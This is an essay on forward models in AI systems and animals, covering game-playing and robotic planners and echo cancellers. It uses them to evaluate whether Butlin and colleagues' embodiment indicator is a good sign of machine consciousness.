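Planning is more useful when the best first move looks bad. Suppose the window is 170 degrees to the right, each turn covers 10 degrees, and a cable stops the camera from turning more than 100 degrees to the right or 200 to the left. A planner that looks one turn ahead will keep turning the camera right, because each turn brings it closer to the window, until the cable stops it 70 degrees short. The camera can reach the window by turning 190 degrees to the left, but the first left turn takes it further away. It needs 13 left turns to get closer than 70 degrees, and there are 8,192 possible sequences of 13 left or right turns.

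Tree search avoids trying every possible sequence of actions. The planner treats the present state as the root of a tree, with a branch for each possible action and further branches from each predicted state. Monte Carlo tree search, the version that Go programs use, grows the tree through many short simulations. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well or that the program has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The program estimates how good that position is and uses the estimate to update the score of every move that led there. Later simulations try the more promising moves more often.

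### AlphaGo and MuZero

AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world's best human Go players, planned this way. In the notation used earlier, x is the board position, u is a move, and the rules of Go supply f, because they specify where the new stone goes and which stones it captures. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that earlier successful game-playing planners all relied on known rules or an accurate simulator.

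A program that plays Go has little use for its forward model beyond planning. It can recognise its own stones by their colour, without subtracting a prediction from what it observes. The board also stays still while the program chooses a move, so it has no movement in progress to correct.

MuZero, a program introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, has to learn its model. One network turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into a "hidden state", an internal summary of the situation. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third estimates how good each state is and which action to try next. The search runs the second network repeatedly, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was given the rules of the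 games it played. MuZero matched its strength in chess and the Japanese game shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go.

During training, the second network receives the actions that MuZero took, and the program compares the network's predictions with what followed. During a search, the network receives hypothetical actions. MuZero never takes most of them, so the program has no real results to compare with their predicted ones.

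MuZero's model would also be hard to use in perception. The model only has to predict rewards, good actions and the value of states, so its hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. It therefore produces no expected image to subtract from the actual one. At each turn, MuZero also computes its starting state from recent observations instead of correcting its earlier prediction.

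The effect of removing the model depends on the game and on whether one removes it during training or afterward. In Go, extra search continued to help a fully trained MuZero, which kept pace with a program that searched with the true rules. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. MuZero played them well even with a single simulation, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network that proposes moves had absorbed the benefits of search during training. A comparable program that trained without search learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

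### Three uses of the camera's model

The camera can use the same forward model for perception, control and planning.

| | Perception | Control | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether the cat moved | Stop on target although the image arrives late | Find a way round to the window |
| Commands the model receives | The turn the motor has just made | Turns already sent but not yet visible in the image | Turns the controller could send |
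| Check against actual input | When the new image arrives | When the late image arrives | None during the search |
| What the result changes | How the system interprets the image | The estimate of the camera's present angle, and so the next command | Which of the possible turns the controller sends |
| What fails without the model | The camera's own motion looks like motion in the room | The camera overshoots or has to turn gently | The controller needs a fixed rule, a trained habit or real attempts |

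The last row assumes that the system has nothing else that could replace the model, such as a sensor on the motor shaft in the first column. After turning, a planner may also compare the result with the prediction to improve the model, but it has already chosen the turn by then.

Planning with a forward model, as AlphaGo did, is not enough to make a system embodied in the sense Butlin and colleagues propose, but it does not rule out embodiment. If the camera planned its route to the window and also subtracted its own motion from the image, the subtraction would still count towards embodiment. A system can also meet the condition on use without planning. For example, the electric fish's hunting pathway cancels the effect of a pulse the fish has commanded, and the experiments give no evidence that it compares pulses the fish might emit.

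### Replanning during a movement

Many robots plan while they move. In model predictive control, the controller predicts the results of possible command sequences over a limited period, picks the best sequence and carries out only its first command. It then observes the result and plans again, and a fast controller can do this many times a second. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes a common version, in which the planner repeatedly reduces the distance between the predicted state and the goal.

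Replanning makes up for some of the model's errors. Suppose the window is 40 degrees to the right and the weak motor turns the camera only 8 degrees for every 10 commanded, but the model predicts the full 10. The planner commands 40 degrees and the camera turns 32. The next image shows the window 8 degrees away, so the planner commands 8 and the camera turns 6.4, which leaves 1.6. The camera closes in on the window because the planner starts again from each new image, even though it never compares a predicted image with an actual one. A planner's success at feedback control is therefore not evidence that it uses its model in perception or to estimate its state.

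The planner does need to know its starting point, and one observation may not reveal it. PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, controls simulated bodies using only images. In one task, a cart that has to swing up a pole can roll out of the camera's view. PlaNet therefore keeps an estimate of the current state. At each step, it uses its latest action to carry the previous estimate forward, then revises the result with the new image. Hafner and colleagues compare the model to the Kalman filter described earlier.

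PlaNet then plans from this estimate using the cross-entropy method. It draws many action sequences at random, uses the model to predict the reward from each, and keeps the best ones. It then draws new sequences similar to these and repeats the process several times. Finally, it averages the best sequences, performs the first action of that average, and plans again when the next image arrives. PlaNet has no separate network for choosing actions, so it cannot choose them without the model.

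PlaNet uses the same learned transition rule in two ways at every step, so calling the whole system "a planner" would leave one out. To update its estimate, it applies the rule to an action it has taken, and can correct the result with the next image. This use belongs in the control column of the table. To plan, PlaNet compares action sequences by applying the rule to thousands of possible actions, with no images to correct the results.

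### Dreamer's estimates and imagined futures

Dreamer, a later system, separates the two uses in time. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applied its third version to more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to the video game *Minecraft*, in which it learned to collect diamonds without human examples. Its world model, called a recurrent state-space model, has the same basic design as PlaNet's. With u for the action and y for the actual input, its central part is

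h = f(last h, last z, last u)

z' = p(h)

z = q(h, y)

Here h is a running memory, which the model updates from its previous state and the action just taken. The second line uses this memory to predict z', a compact description of the next input. The third line combines the memory with the actual input to produce z, the description Dreamer then uses. Both p and q give probabilities, from which the program draws a sample. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls z' the prior and z the posterior, the usual statistical terms for an estimate before and after new evidence.

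The memory matters when the sensory input is ambiguous. If the motorised camera faces a blank wall, a turn of 10 degrees leaves the image unchanged. A system that relied on the image alone would lose track of the camera's angle, but h could record the turn because the command is one of its inputs. While Dreamer acts, its model performs state estimation by updating its state with each action actually taken and correcting that state with each new sensory input.

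During training, by contrast, Dreamer runs the model without further real input. It starts from a situation it has experienced, and its action-choosing network, the actor, proposes an action. The model then uses the prediction z' in place of z to update h. The program repeats this for up to 16 steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that point. The program adjusts the actor to favour actions that lead to higher predicted rewards.

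*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this "background planning". It counts as planning because the actions are only possible ones, and their predicted results change what Dreamer will do. But Dreamer finishes planning before it needs to act. Hafner and colleagues report that it then takes its actions straight from the actor "without lookahead". Deleting the imagined futures after training would therefore not affect how well it plays. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap train Dreamer 4 the same way.

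The running memory cannot be deleted so easily, since the actor takes both h and z as input. If the actor failed without h, that would be weak evidence of prediction, because it might need h only for information about earlier observations, or might fail because part of its usual input was missing. As with Jordan and Jacobs's model, a better test would be to keep the past inputs the same and give the memory a false record of the last action. If the estimate z changes in the way that action would have changed the scene, then what the model has learned about the effects of actions is influencing Dreamer's estimate of the current state.

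### A robot arm that stops to plan

V-JEPA 2-AC presents the opposite difficulty, because its model predicts the effects of real movements but is used only to choose them. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to fill in missing parts of scenes, using more than a million hours of internet video without any data about actions. The network predicts an abstract description of the missing part, so it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze the part of the network that describes images and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor receives the current description, the position of the gripper and an action, and predicts the description a quarter of a second later.

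To move the arm, a person gives the planner a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find the action whose predicted result is most like that picture. The arm carries out the action, the camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again. In the main comparison, the planner tested 800 possible actions in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per movement.

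Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had not supplied any training data. It picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, which imitates recorded demonstrations and has no forward model, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. Both systems succeeded every time when the arm only had to reach a position. The comparison suggests that planning helped with objects, but the systems also differed in design and training, so it does not show how much the forward model contributed.

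Here too, replanning helped compensate for an imperfect model. In one test, the arm needed to move 0.1 units along one axis to match the goal, but the model gave the best score to a movement of about 0.05. Moving half the needed distance does little harm if the planner can then choose another movement.

Judged by the questions in the table, V-JEPA 2-AC uses its forward model for planning. The predictor receives movements that the arm might make, and the planner discards the predictions once it has chosen a movement. The next plan starts from the new image and the measured position of the gripper. The model need not compensate for delay, because the system waits for each movement to finish before sending another command. A separate low-level controller drives the joints.

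The training data also limit what the model can learn about the system's own output. Assran and colleagues calculated each "action" from the change in the gripper's measured position between frames. If the command was to move 10 centimetres but a weak motor moved the gripper only 8, the action in the training data would be 8 centimetres. The model would learn how an 8-centimetre movement changes the image, but not that the arm falls short of its commands.

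V-JEPA 2-AC's model captures direct and systematic effects of movement on visual input, which AlphaGo's model does not. The camera is fixed outside the arm, so the predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. The researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well, partly because the robot's base was often out of view. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore has roughly the kind of model that an embodied system needs, but it does not use the model in perception or to correct a movement in progress. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which describes a similar predictor trained on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations, also treats planning as a central use of such models.

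### One mechanism for movement and imagination

The brain may use the same forward model for planning and control. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, calls this model an emulator. While a person moves, the emulator predicts sensory feedback, as the forward model in a Kalman filter does. Grush proposes that the brain can also run the emulator "off-line" to produce imagery and estimate the outcomes of different actions.

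To go off-line, the brain has to both stop the command from reaching the muscles and set the filter's gain to zero so that the senses no longer correct the prediction. Suppose the motorised camera's controller disconnects the motor and sends the model a command to turn 10 degrees, but leaves the gain at 0.2. The model predicts an angle of 10, the image shows the camera still at 0, and the corrected estimate is 8. At the next step the estimate falls to 6.4, then to about 5.1, so the imagined turn gradually fades. With the gain at zero, the estimate stays at 10.

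If the gain is zero but commands still reach the motor, the camera turns and its model estimates the angle from those commands alone, without correction from images. This is still control, so using a forward model for control does not require checking its predictions against actual input. Turning the camera this way differs from imagining the turn because the motor carries out the command. Planning takes more than imagining one turn, because a planner must also score several possibilities and choose among them.

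Grush supports his theory with evidence about imagined movement. Many of the brain's motor areas, and the cerebellum, become active when people imagine moving, and an imagined movement takes about as long as a real one. These findings would also fit a simpler theory on which imagery is just activity in the motor areas, without an emulator. Grush objects that a motor command differs from the feeling of a movement, so something has to convert the command into the feeling. He compares this to a pilot who moves her hands and feet without an aircraft or a flight simulator, and so gets no instrument readings.

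Grush also points to people who still feel a limb after an amputation. They can often move the phantom limb if the real one was not paralysed beforehand, but often cannot if it was. An emulator would explain this, because during the paralysis it would have learned that commands to the limb have no effect. But Grush cites a personal communication for the pattern and says it has exceptions. The pattern also does not show that one emulator serves both movement and imagery, since two separate models that learned from the same paralysed limb would make the same prediction.

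If Grush is right, evidence that a person can imagine the results of movements is also evidence that the person has a model that helps control those movements. This inference depends on how human brains are built, so it does not apply to programs such as MuZero, whose designers gave it a model only for search.

### The timescale objection

Planning usually looks further ahead than motor control, and a critic could argue that this is the only difference between them. Control would then be planning over a fraction of a second, and any line between the two would be arbitrary. Model predictive control seems to support this objection, because a planner that repeats its search fast enough can steer a moving body. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that also seems to support it. LeCun argues that machines should learn predictions at several levels and timescales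 and use them for both planning and model predictive control. A system designed this way might have no obvious point where control ends and planning begins.

Planning with a forward model does not require a different timescale from estimating the current state. PlaNet, for example, uses one transition rule with the same time step for both. To update its estimate, it applies the rule to the action it just took and corrects the result with an image. To plan, it applies the rule to possible actions and compares the predicted results, with no images to correct them.

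Control can also be slow. Grush illustrates the Kalman filter with a ship's navigation team, which uses the ship's last estimated position, engine speed and rudder angle to predict where it should be, then corrects the prediction with bearings on landmarks or stars. Each cycle may take minutes, but the team is still predicting the effect of orders that the ship has carried out, as the brain does for a moving hand. If the captain asks where two possible courses would lead, the team can plan with the same chart and calculation, and may finish faster than it completes one cycle.

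The objection is stronger if it is about the boundary between control and planning rather than timescale. A controller might test a command in its model, predict that the camera would overshoot, and reduce the command before sending it. By the table, this is planning because the controller considered a command it did not send, though it tested only one candidate and made one revision. Yet many engineers would call this ordinary motor control. Butlin and colleagues' own examples of how motor control uses forward models include comparing a limb's expected position with a goal and adjusting the movement.

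How such cases are classified depends on whether "control" includes choosing a movement or only tracking and correcting one. On the broader reading, V-JEPA 2-AC's planner controls the arm, and Assran and colleagues describe their experiments as both planning and robot control. But anyone who adopts the broader reading needs a reason to exclude AlphaGo, which also uses its model to choose what to do next. It would be circular to exclude AlphaGo because an arm is part of a body, since the criterion is supposed to explain what having a body amounts to for such a system. The reason could instead be that the arm's movements change the camera's view directly and systematically, whereas the next position AlphaGo receives also depends on its opponent. In that case, the two systems would be distinguished by what their models represent, and the difference between planning and control would matter little.

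## The argument from forward models to embodiment and consciousness

Butlin and colleagues listed indicators to help judge whether an AI system might be conscious, meaning that it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing a colour. They took most of the indicators from particular neuroscientific theories, but the one for embodiment began with a comparison between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the people and animals we usually take to be conscious. AlexNet labels pictures one at a time, and its labels do not affect which picture comes next. It pursues no goals and has no body. They asked whether such differences are evidence against consciousness in AI, and arrived at one indicator for agency and another for embodiment.

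### What the indicator requires

To meet the embodiment indicator, a system must have a model of its "output-input contingencies", the ways its outputs change its later inputs. Such a model is a forward model. It must capture at least some "systematic effects", and the system must rely on it either to perceive or to control what it does.

A system can meet the agency indicator without being embodied. Butlin and colleagues count a system as an agent if its outputs affect its later inputs, it chooses outputs that bring it closer to a goal, and it has learned to do so. They class AlphaGo as an agent, but in their view it lacks a position that limits what it can observe and do, complex moving parts that need continuous control, and outputs that are movements. The embodiment indicator translates these features into computational terms. A system with moving sensors has to distinguish the changes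 it caused from changes in the world, and a system with complicated limbs has to keep track of them. A forward model helps with both tasks, which is why the indicator mentions perception and control but not planning.

Butlin and colleagues illustrate "systematic effects" with how turning one's head changes what one sees. Such an effect follows a rule. When the motorised camera turns twice as far, the image shifts twice as far, whatever the camera is pointed at. A model that captures the rule can predict the result of a turn the camera has never made, in a room it has never been in. On this reading, the word "systematic" excludes a timed gate like the cricket's, as well as a memorised list of past outputs and the inputs that followed them.

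Butlin and colleagues also suggest that Go programs may fail this part of the indicator, because every position they receive may depend on the opponent's move. This is less convincing, because AlphaGo's effects on the board are as direct and regular as the camera's effects on its image. After AlphaGo places a stone, the next position normally shows that stone where the program put it, any captured stones removed, and one new stone from the opponent. The opponent's stone is a change that AlphaGo didn't cause, like the cat's walking while the camera turns. The better reason to exclude AlphaGo is that it uses its model only for planning.

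### Why the wording ignores the outside world

The indicator defines embodiment without mentioning a body or surroundings that the system can affect, because Butlin and colleagues assume computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They acknowledge that the thesis is disputed and adopt it as a working hypothesis, partly because it makes the workings of an AI system relevant to whether the system is conscious. If the thesis is true, two systems that perform the same computations must be alike in consciousness, whatever their surroundings.

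Requiring real interaction with the world for consciousness would break this rule. Suppose an engineer saves the complete state of the camera's controller, lets it run for a minute and records every image it receives. She then restores the saved state, unplugs the motor and feeds in the recording at the same speed. If the program contains no randomness, it will send the same commands, make the same predictions and compute the same prediction errors. (Flies in a playback test respond differently the second time because experimenters cannot restore their earlier state.) The program's computations are identical in both runs, but its commands affect the images it receives only in the first. If real interaction were necessary for consciousness, the two runs could differ in consciousness despite identical computations.

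Butlin and colleagues make the same point with a system whose inputs match its outputs by chance. They therefore word the indicator "narrowly", so that it describes only what happens inside the system. They accept the odd consequence that a system could in a sense misrepresent itself as embodied and still satisfy the indicator.

Virtual bodies count for the same reason. A program that steers a figure through a simulated room can learn how each step changes the simulated view, and use this to distinguish changes caused by its own movement from those caused by a door opening. A robot in a real room could perform the same computations. Anyone who wants to count the robot but not the program has to find a computational difference between them or give up computational functionalism. Particular programs may well differ from the robot, since a simulator can give a program its figure's exact position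 and so remove much of the need for a forward model, but this wouldn't rule out virtual bodies in general.

### The argument in five steps

Butlin and colleagues do not number the steps of their reasoning, but it comes to this:

1. The input to a moving system mixes reafference with exafference.
2. To separate them, the system has to predict the effects of its own outputs.
3. A system that separates them in this way implicitly distinguishes itself from its environment.
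4. In computational terms, embodiment consists in drawing this distinction, or in controlling a body by means of such predictions.
5. Embodiment in this sense makes consciousness more likely.

The first three steps support only the use of a forward model in perception. A system could meet the condition by using its model only to compensate for late feedback, without separating the input it causes from input with external causes. A link between this use and consciousness would need separate support. Butlin and colleagues find some in the midbrain theory, which holds that consciousness depends on an integrated model of the animal in its surroundings, used in perception, the choice of actions and control. But on that theory, consciousness requires much more than a correction for delay.

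### Separating input without a prediction

*Consciousness in active inference* points out that sensory receptors respond the same way whatever activates them, with a few exceptions. In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Gáspár Jékely, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Fred Keijzer describe a sensor that would never pick up reafference because it measures daylight to set the body clock of an animal fixed to one spot. This exception requires the animal to stay in place, so it does not affect the claim about moving systems.

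Jékely and colleagues also object to treating reafference only as interference. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims to detect whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, which it could not do by waiting in still water. When an animal moves forward, its view expands outwards from a single point, which shows where it is heading. In both cases the useful information is in the reafference, and an organism that subtracted all of it would lose that information. The input is still a mixture, but removing the self-caused part is only one of the things an organism might do with it.

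The claim that separation requires prediction is harder to defend. A sensor on the camera's motor shaft could achieve the separation instead, and house flies appear to manage it with a plain feedback loop. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis*, which swims by beating tiny hairs, has an even simpler solution. Water flows past most of its body as it swims, but the flow speed is zero at a point on the front tip of its head, where it has flow-sensing cells. Jékely and colleagues suggest that the larva's own swimming therefore does not stimulate these cells, so their position filters out the reafference without any prediction and leaves them free to respond to outside currents.

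They add that an animal that makes the same movement over and over may not need a circuit to register it, because the effects are always the same. Nobody has yet found a corollary discharge in jellyfish, comb jellies or sponges, although these animals may have one.

A defender of the argument can reply that these solutions work only in favourable conditions. After a burst of swimming, a fish glides without moving its muscles, and the water still stimulates the flow sensors along its body. In zebrafish, the corollary discharge can continue during the glide. Jékely and colleagues conclude that subtracting the command would not be enough, because the nervous system has to allow for the command's effects, which depend on the weight of the body and the properties of water. A gate that stayed shut slightly longer than the command might work just as well here. But the more varied an animal's movements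 and the longer their effects last, the less a fixed gate or a well-placed sensor can achieve.

It would therefore be more accurate to say that prediction is a good way to separate the two kinds of input, and perhaps the only good one for a system with many kinds of movement. But then a system that used extra sensors to distinguish its own effects well would fail the indicator, even though it performed the function that led Butlin and colleagues to include the indicator.

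### Hurley's perspective and the body-self

The idea that separating the two kinds of input involves a self comes largely from the philosopher Susan Hurley. In her book *Consciousness in Action* (1998), she argued that a conscious subject has a perspective, which requires more than receiving information from a particular place. What the subject perceives "depends systematically" on what it does, what it does depends on what it perceives, and it keeps track of how its actions affect its perceptions. Metapsychology's review of the book traces this interdependence to her account of the underlying processes, in which signals run from the senses to the muscles and the effects of movement return as new input. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* attributes to her the stronger view that perception would be impossible without agency.

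Keeping track of one's effects in this sense does not require thinking "I did that". A monkey's brainstem can cancel the expected signal from a head movement even if the monkey has no concept of itself. This is why the distinction in the argument is called implicit.

Jékely and colleagues give an evolutionary account of something similar. They use the term "body-self" for a form of organisation in which an animal's movements, senses and body shape work together so that it can sense and act as a single unit. An animal can have a body-self without a corollary discharge, and it may distinguish being squeezed from contracting its own muscles because the two stimulate its sensors differently. In their view, an animal with a corollary discharge has a self in a richer sense, because its nervous system actively marks the difference between self and other.

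A forward model separates the effects of the system's outputs from everything else, and this division does not coincide with the edge of the body. If the motorised camera has a cooling fan that shakes the image, and the controller sends the fan no commands, the shaking stays in the remainder along with the cat. The model treats the fan's effects as external even though the fan is part of the machine. Calling this a distinction between self and environment is reasonable shorthand, provided that "self" means only the source of the system's outputs.

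### A speakerphone that subtracts its own sound

A speakerphone plays the voice of a distant caller through a loudspeaker, and its microphone picks that voice up again, both directly and after it has bounced off the walls. Without correction, callers would hear their own words come back a moment later. An adaptive echo canceller prevents this by learning how the loudspeaker affects the microphone and subtracting the result. In the notation used earlier, with u for the output, y for the actual input and y' for the predicted input, a common version works as follows:

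y'(t) = w₀u(t) + w₁u(t−1) + … + wₙu(t−n)

e(t) = y(t) − y'(t)

change in wₖ = ε × u(t−k) × e(t)

The first line predicts the sound at the microphone from what the loudspeaker is playing now and what it played over the last n steps. Each weight w represents how much of the sound arrives after a particular delay. The second line subtracts the prediction, and the phone transmits the remainder e. The third line corrects the weights with the same rule that corrected the model of the camera's weak motor, using u(t−k) as the sensitivity of the prediction to wₖ.

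Suppose half of a sound reaches the microphone at once and a fifth of it returns from a wall one step later, so the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.2. Both weights start at 0, ε is 0.005, and the loudspeaker plays a click of strength 10. The microphone picks up 5 and then 2. The first weight rises by 0.005 × 10 × 5 = 0.25 and the second by 0.005 × 10 × 2 = 0.1, so each is halfway to its correct value after one click. The next click leaves errors of 2.5 and 1, and the errors continue to halve. Once the weights are correct, if someone in the room makes a sound of strength 3 just as a click arrives, the microphone picks up 8, the canceller subtracts 5, and 3 remains. (That remainder would also disturb the weights, as the cat disturbed the camera's model, so engineers usually slow or stop the learning while someone in the room is talking.)

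The canceller seems to satisfy every part of the indicator. It has learned how its outputs affect its inputs. The effects are systematic, since the same weights predict the echo of sentences the loudspeaker has not played before. The phone also uses the model to separate outside sounds from the echo. Yet hardly anyone would call a speakerphone embodied in a sense relevant to consciousness.

The phone transmits sound, which may not count as perceiving it, but a voice assistant can use the same canceller to recognise a spoken request while it is playing music. If recognising speech counts as perception in a machine, the assistant uses the model in perception.

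Another way to exclude the phone is to tighten the criterion. Hurley's account gives a principled reason to do so, since it also requires a subject's actions to depend on what it perceives. The phone's loudspeaker plays whatever the distant caller says, so its output does not depend on its microphone in this way. The agency indicator would exclude the phone too. Butlin and colleagues say that a system with a suitable forward model is likely, but not guaranteed, to be an agent. But neither requirement clearly excludes the voice assistant, because it chooses its answers based on what it has picked up.

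A stricter rule might require the outputs to move the sensors, as turning the head moves the eyes. This would exclude both devices, since neither changes its position. It would also exclude the electric fish's hunting pathway, which predicts the effects of an electric pulse rather than a movement. Excluding that pathway would be hard to justify, because it is among the best evidence that animals have learned forward models.

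It is better to accept that the echo canceller meets the indicator as worded, and to treat embodiment as a matter of degree, as Jékely and colleagues treat the body-self. The canceller has one output, one input and a few weights, and the rest of the phone doesn't use what it has learned. A monkey has many outputs that affect several senses at once, and its predictions influence where it looks next. On this view, embodiment could increase with the variety of outputs a model covers, the number of senses it connects and how much the rest of the system depends on it. The disadvantage is that yes-or-no indicators are easier to apply, and nobody has proposed a scale for comparing a speakerphone, a fish and a monkey.

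### Having a body and modelling one

Many philosophers who stress embodiment would say that the criterion leaves out the body. One group argues that being alive is what matters. Living things repair themselves, regulate their temperature and chemistry, and persist because of their own activity. According to the philosopher Evan Thompson, an organism has a point of view because of this self-producing organisation. A forward model can exist in a system with nothing to maintain, so on his account it could not give that system a point of view.

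Butlin and colleagues considered an indicator for self-maintenance but decided against it. They imagine a system that works to keep an "energy measure" from falling too low, although an outside operator supplies its energy and it would survive even if the measure fell to zero. This system could perform the same computations as one that really maintained itself. A narrow version of the indicator would have to count both systems, which they judged contrary to the spirit of the theories that emphasise self-maintenance.

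The same complaint applies to the embodiment indicator. Butlin and colleagues cite Godfrey-Smith, among others, for the link between embodied agency and a point of view, and he helped develop the idea of the body-self. But he argues that self-maintenance depends on how molecules behave in water at the nanometre scale, and that artificial systems can resemble organisms only in a coarse way that would not be enough for consciousness. He could therefore accept much of the argument as it applies to animals and still deny that it extends to machines.

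The experience of owning a body presents another difficulty. In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand in time with it. Many people soon feel as if the rubber hand were theirs. They haven't moved, so the feeling can't come from comparing a motor command with its effects. The illusion suggests that the sense of having a body depends partly on matching what one sees with what one feels, and the indicator doesn't include this matching. A defender could reply that Butlin and colleagues are trying to state what embodiment requires of a system, not everything that people feel about their bodies. This is fair, but it means a system could meet the indicator and still lack much of what embodiment is like for us.

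An objection from the philosopher Andy Clark is more serious, partly because Butlin and colleagues quote him in support of their account. Clark describes the body as a stable platform whose features can be relied on by the brain "without being represented". For example, elastic muscles help steady a limb without the brain having to model them. A robot with well-designed springs in its legs might walk smoothly without predicting anything. It would fail the indicator but still be an excellent example of embodiment in Clark's sense.

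The reply depends on computational functionalism. If only computations matter to consciousness, a bodily feature that never enters the computations can matter only indirectly, by changing what the system has to compute. The indicator is meant to identify the part of embodiment that could matter to consciousness if this working hypothesis is true. Someone who rejects the hypothesis has no reason to accept that embodiment consists only of this part. The disagreement about living bodies is therefore mostly about computational functionalism, and evidence about forward models cannot settle it.

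### Merker and the sensorimotor theory

In *The liabilities of mobility*, the neuroscientist Björn Merker (2005) gives a reason to connect the problem of self-caused input with consciousness. He notes that we are aware of a stable world in which we can act, but not of the calculations that extract this world from the input of eyes, ears and skin mounted on a body with many joints, or of the thousands of muscle movements that carry out our intentions. He infers that consciousness arose to solve a decision-making problem in mobile animals with centralised brains, and that its roots are correspondingly old. *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, a commentary on his article, explores what this idea implies for artificial agents.

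Merker's observation is also a problem for the argument. If we are unaware of the calculations that correct for our own movement, the forward model runs outside consciousness and produces a result. A mechanical stabiliser that kept a camera's picture steady would produce a similar result without a model. Merker's account links consciousness to the use of a stable scene to decide what to do, which the indicator does not require. In an animal with eyes on a swivelling head, it may be hard to have the scene without the model, so the model is some evidence for the scene, but a machine can easily have one without the other.

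Another source is sensorimotor theory. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the connections. The engineers no longer know which screen shows what or which lever moves which part, but they can work it out by pressing buttons and watching how the displays change. According to O'Regan and Noë, a nerve signal is visual or auditory because of how it changes with movement, not because of anything in the signal itself. Turning the eyes shifts and distorts the image in a regular way, and closing them makes it go blank, but neither affects sounds. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. They argue that visual experience occurs when an organism masters the laws that govern such changes.

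Butlin and colleagues take the theory to imply that consciousness requires learning a model of output-input contingencies and using it in perception. This fits the engineers' view well. But O'Regan and Noë reject the idea that the brain constructs an inner picture and corrects it for movement. When the eye looks away from the middle of a straight line, the line's image on the retina becomes curved, but they argue that the brain does not need to straighten it. If the eye moves along the line, which they assume for simplicity to be infinitely long, the image does not change, and this is true only of straight lines. An organism that has mastered this rule can recognise the line as straight without a corrected copy. The theory therefore supports the claim that conscious perception depends on knowing how one's outputs affect one's inputs, but not the claim that it depends on subtracting the predicted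 effect.

Neither theory explains why such processing comes with experience. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, raises this objection to earlier accounts that link efference copies with consciousness, and tries to answer it. When you move your finger against a small object, you mostly notice the object, but when the object moves and hits your finger, you notice something happening to you. Vallortigara suggests that every sensation began as a bodily reaction to a stimulus, and that an efference copy of that reaction makes the stimulus felt. On this account, if you are moving, the copy from your movement cancels the copy from the reaction, so you perceive the object without the sensation.

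His proposal at least identifies a mechanism, but it supports the indicator only indirectly. He describes a comparison between two motor signals, whereas a forward model compares a predicted input with an actual one. He also thinks a felt sensation needs only one sensory neuron, one motor neuron and one neuron between them. If so, consciousness would be extremely widespread, and a sophisticated forward model would add little to the case that a system is conscious.

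### Awareness during paralysis, and simple animals

The claim that embodiment makes consciousness more likely can seem to conflict with an experiment that the American anaesthetist Scott Smith and his colleagues reported in 1947. Smith took enough curare to paralyse him completely, while the others kept him breathing. He could not move, so none of his outputs affected his senses, but he said afterwards that he had been aware the whole time.

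This rules out the view that consciousness requires movement from moment to moment. It does not count against the indicator, which requires having and using a forward model, not a working body. Curare blocks the signal between nerve and muscle, so Smith's brain could still have issued commands and predicted their results, as the brain of a paralysed electric fish does. A better test would be a person who had never been able to act on anything and had never learned a forward model. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers find it conceivable that a being wholly incapable of action could be conscious. They do not claim that the indicator is necessary for consciousness, so a real case would weaken the argument but not refute them.

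Damage to the cerebellum is a closer test. The patients described earlier were clearly conscious, though their predictions seemed to be late or noisy, so consciousness does not depend on forward models being accurate. But their predictions did not seem to be absent, and the brain has other routes for corollary discharges, so these cases don't show whether consciousness could persist without any forward models.

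Simple animals raise the opposite problem, because they may meet the condition without being conscious. Vallortigara quotes Merker's example of a worm starting to crawl. The movement suddenly stimulates many receptors in the worm's skin, yet it does not pull back as it would from an outside touch, so its small nervous system must somehow discount the stimulation caused by its own movement. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, Jékely and colleagues point to one type of cell that encodes the motor commands for head movements.

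A gate could explain the crawling worm, in which case the worm would not meet the indicator. The electric fish is a harder case. Its hunting pathway has a learned model of the effects of the fish's pulse and uses that model in perception, within a circuit close to the sensory input. The fish may be conscious, but nothing about this circuit suggests that it contributes more to consciousness than the mechanisms that regulate the fish's hormones.

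One response is to accept that fish and perhaps worms have some form of experience. Vallortigara is inclined to treat efference-copy mechanisms as a sign of sensation in both vertebrates and invertebrates. Another response is to conclude that a forward model contributes to consciousness only in combination with other things. This fits how Butlin and colleagues use their list of indicators. They consider a system with more indicators a better candidate for consciousness, and they say that some indicators may be necessary without making consciousness much more likely by themselves.

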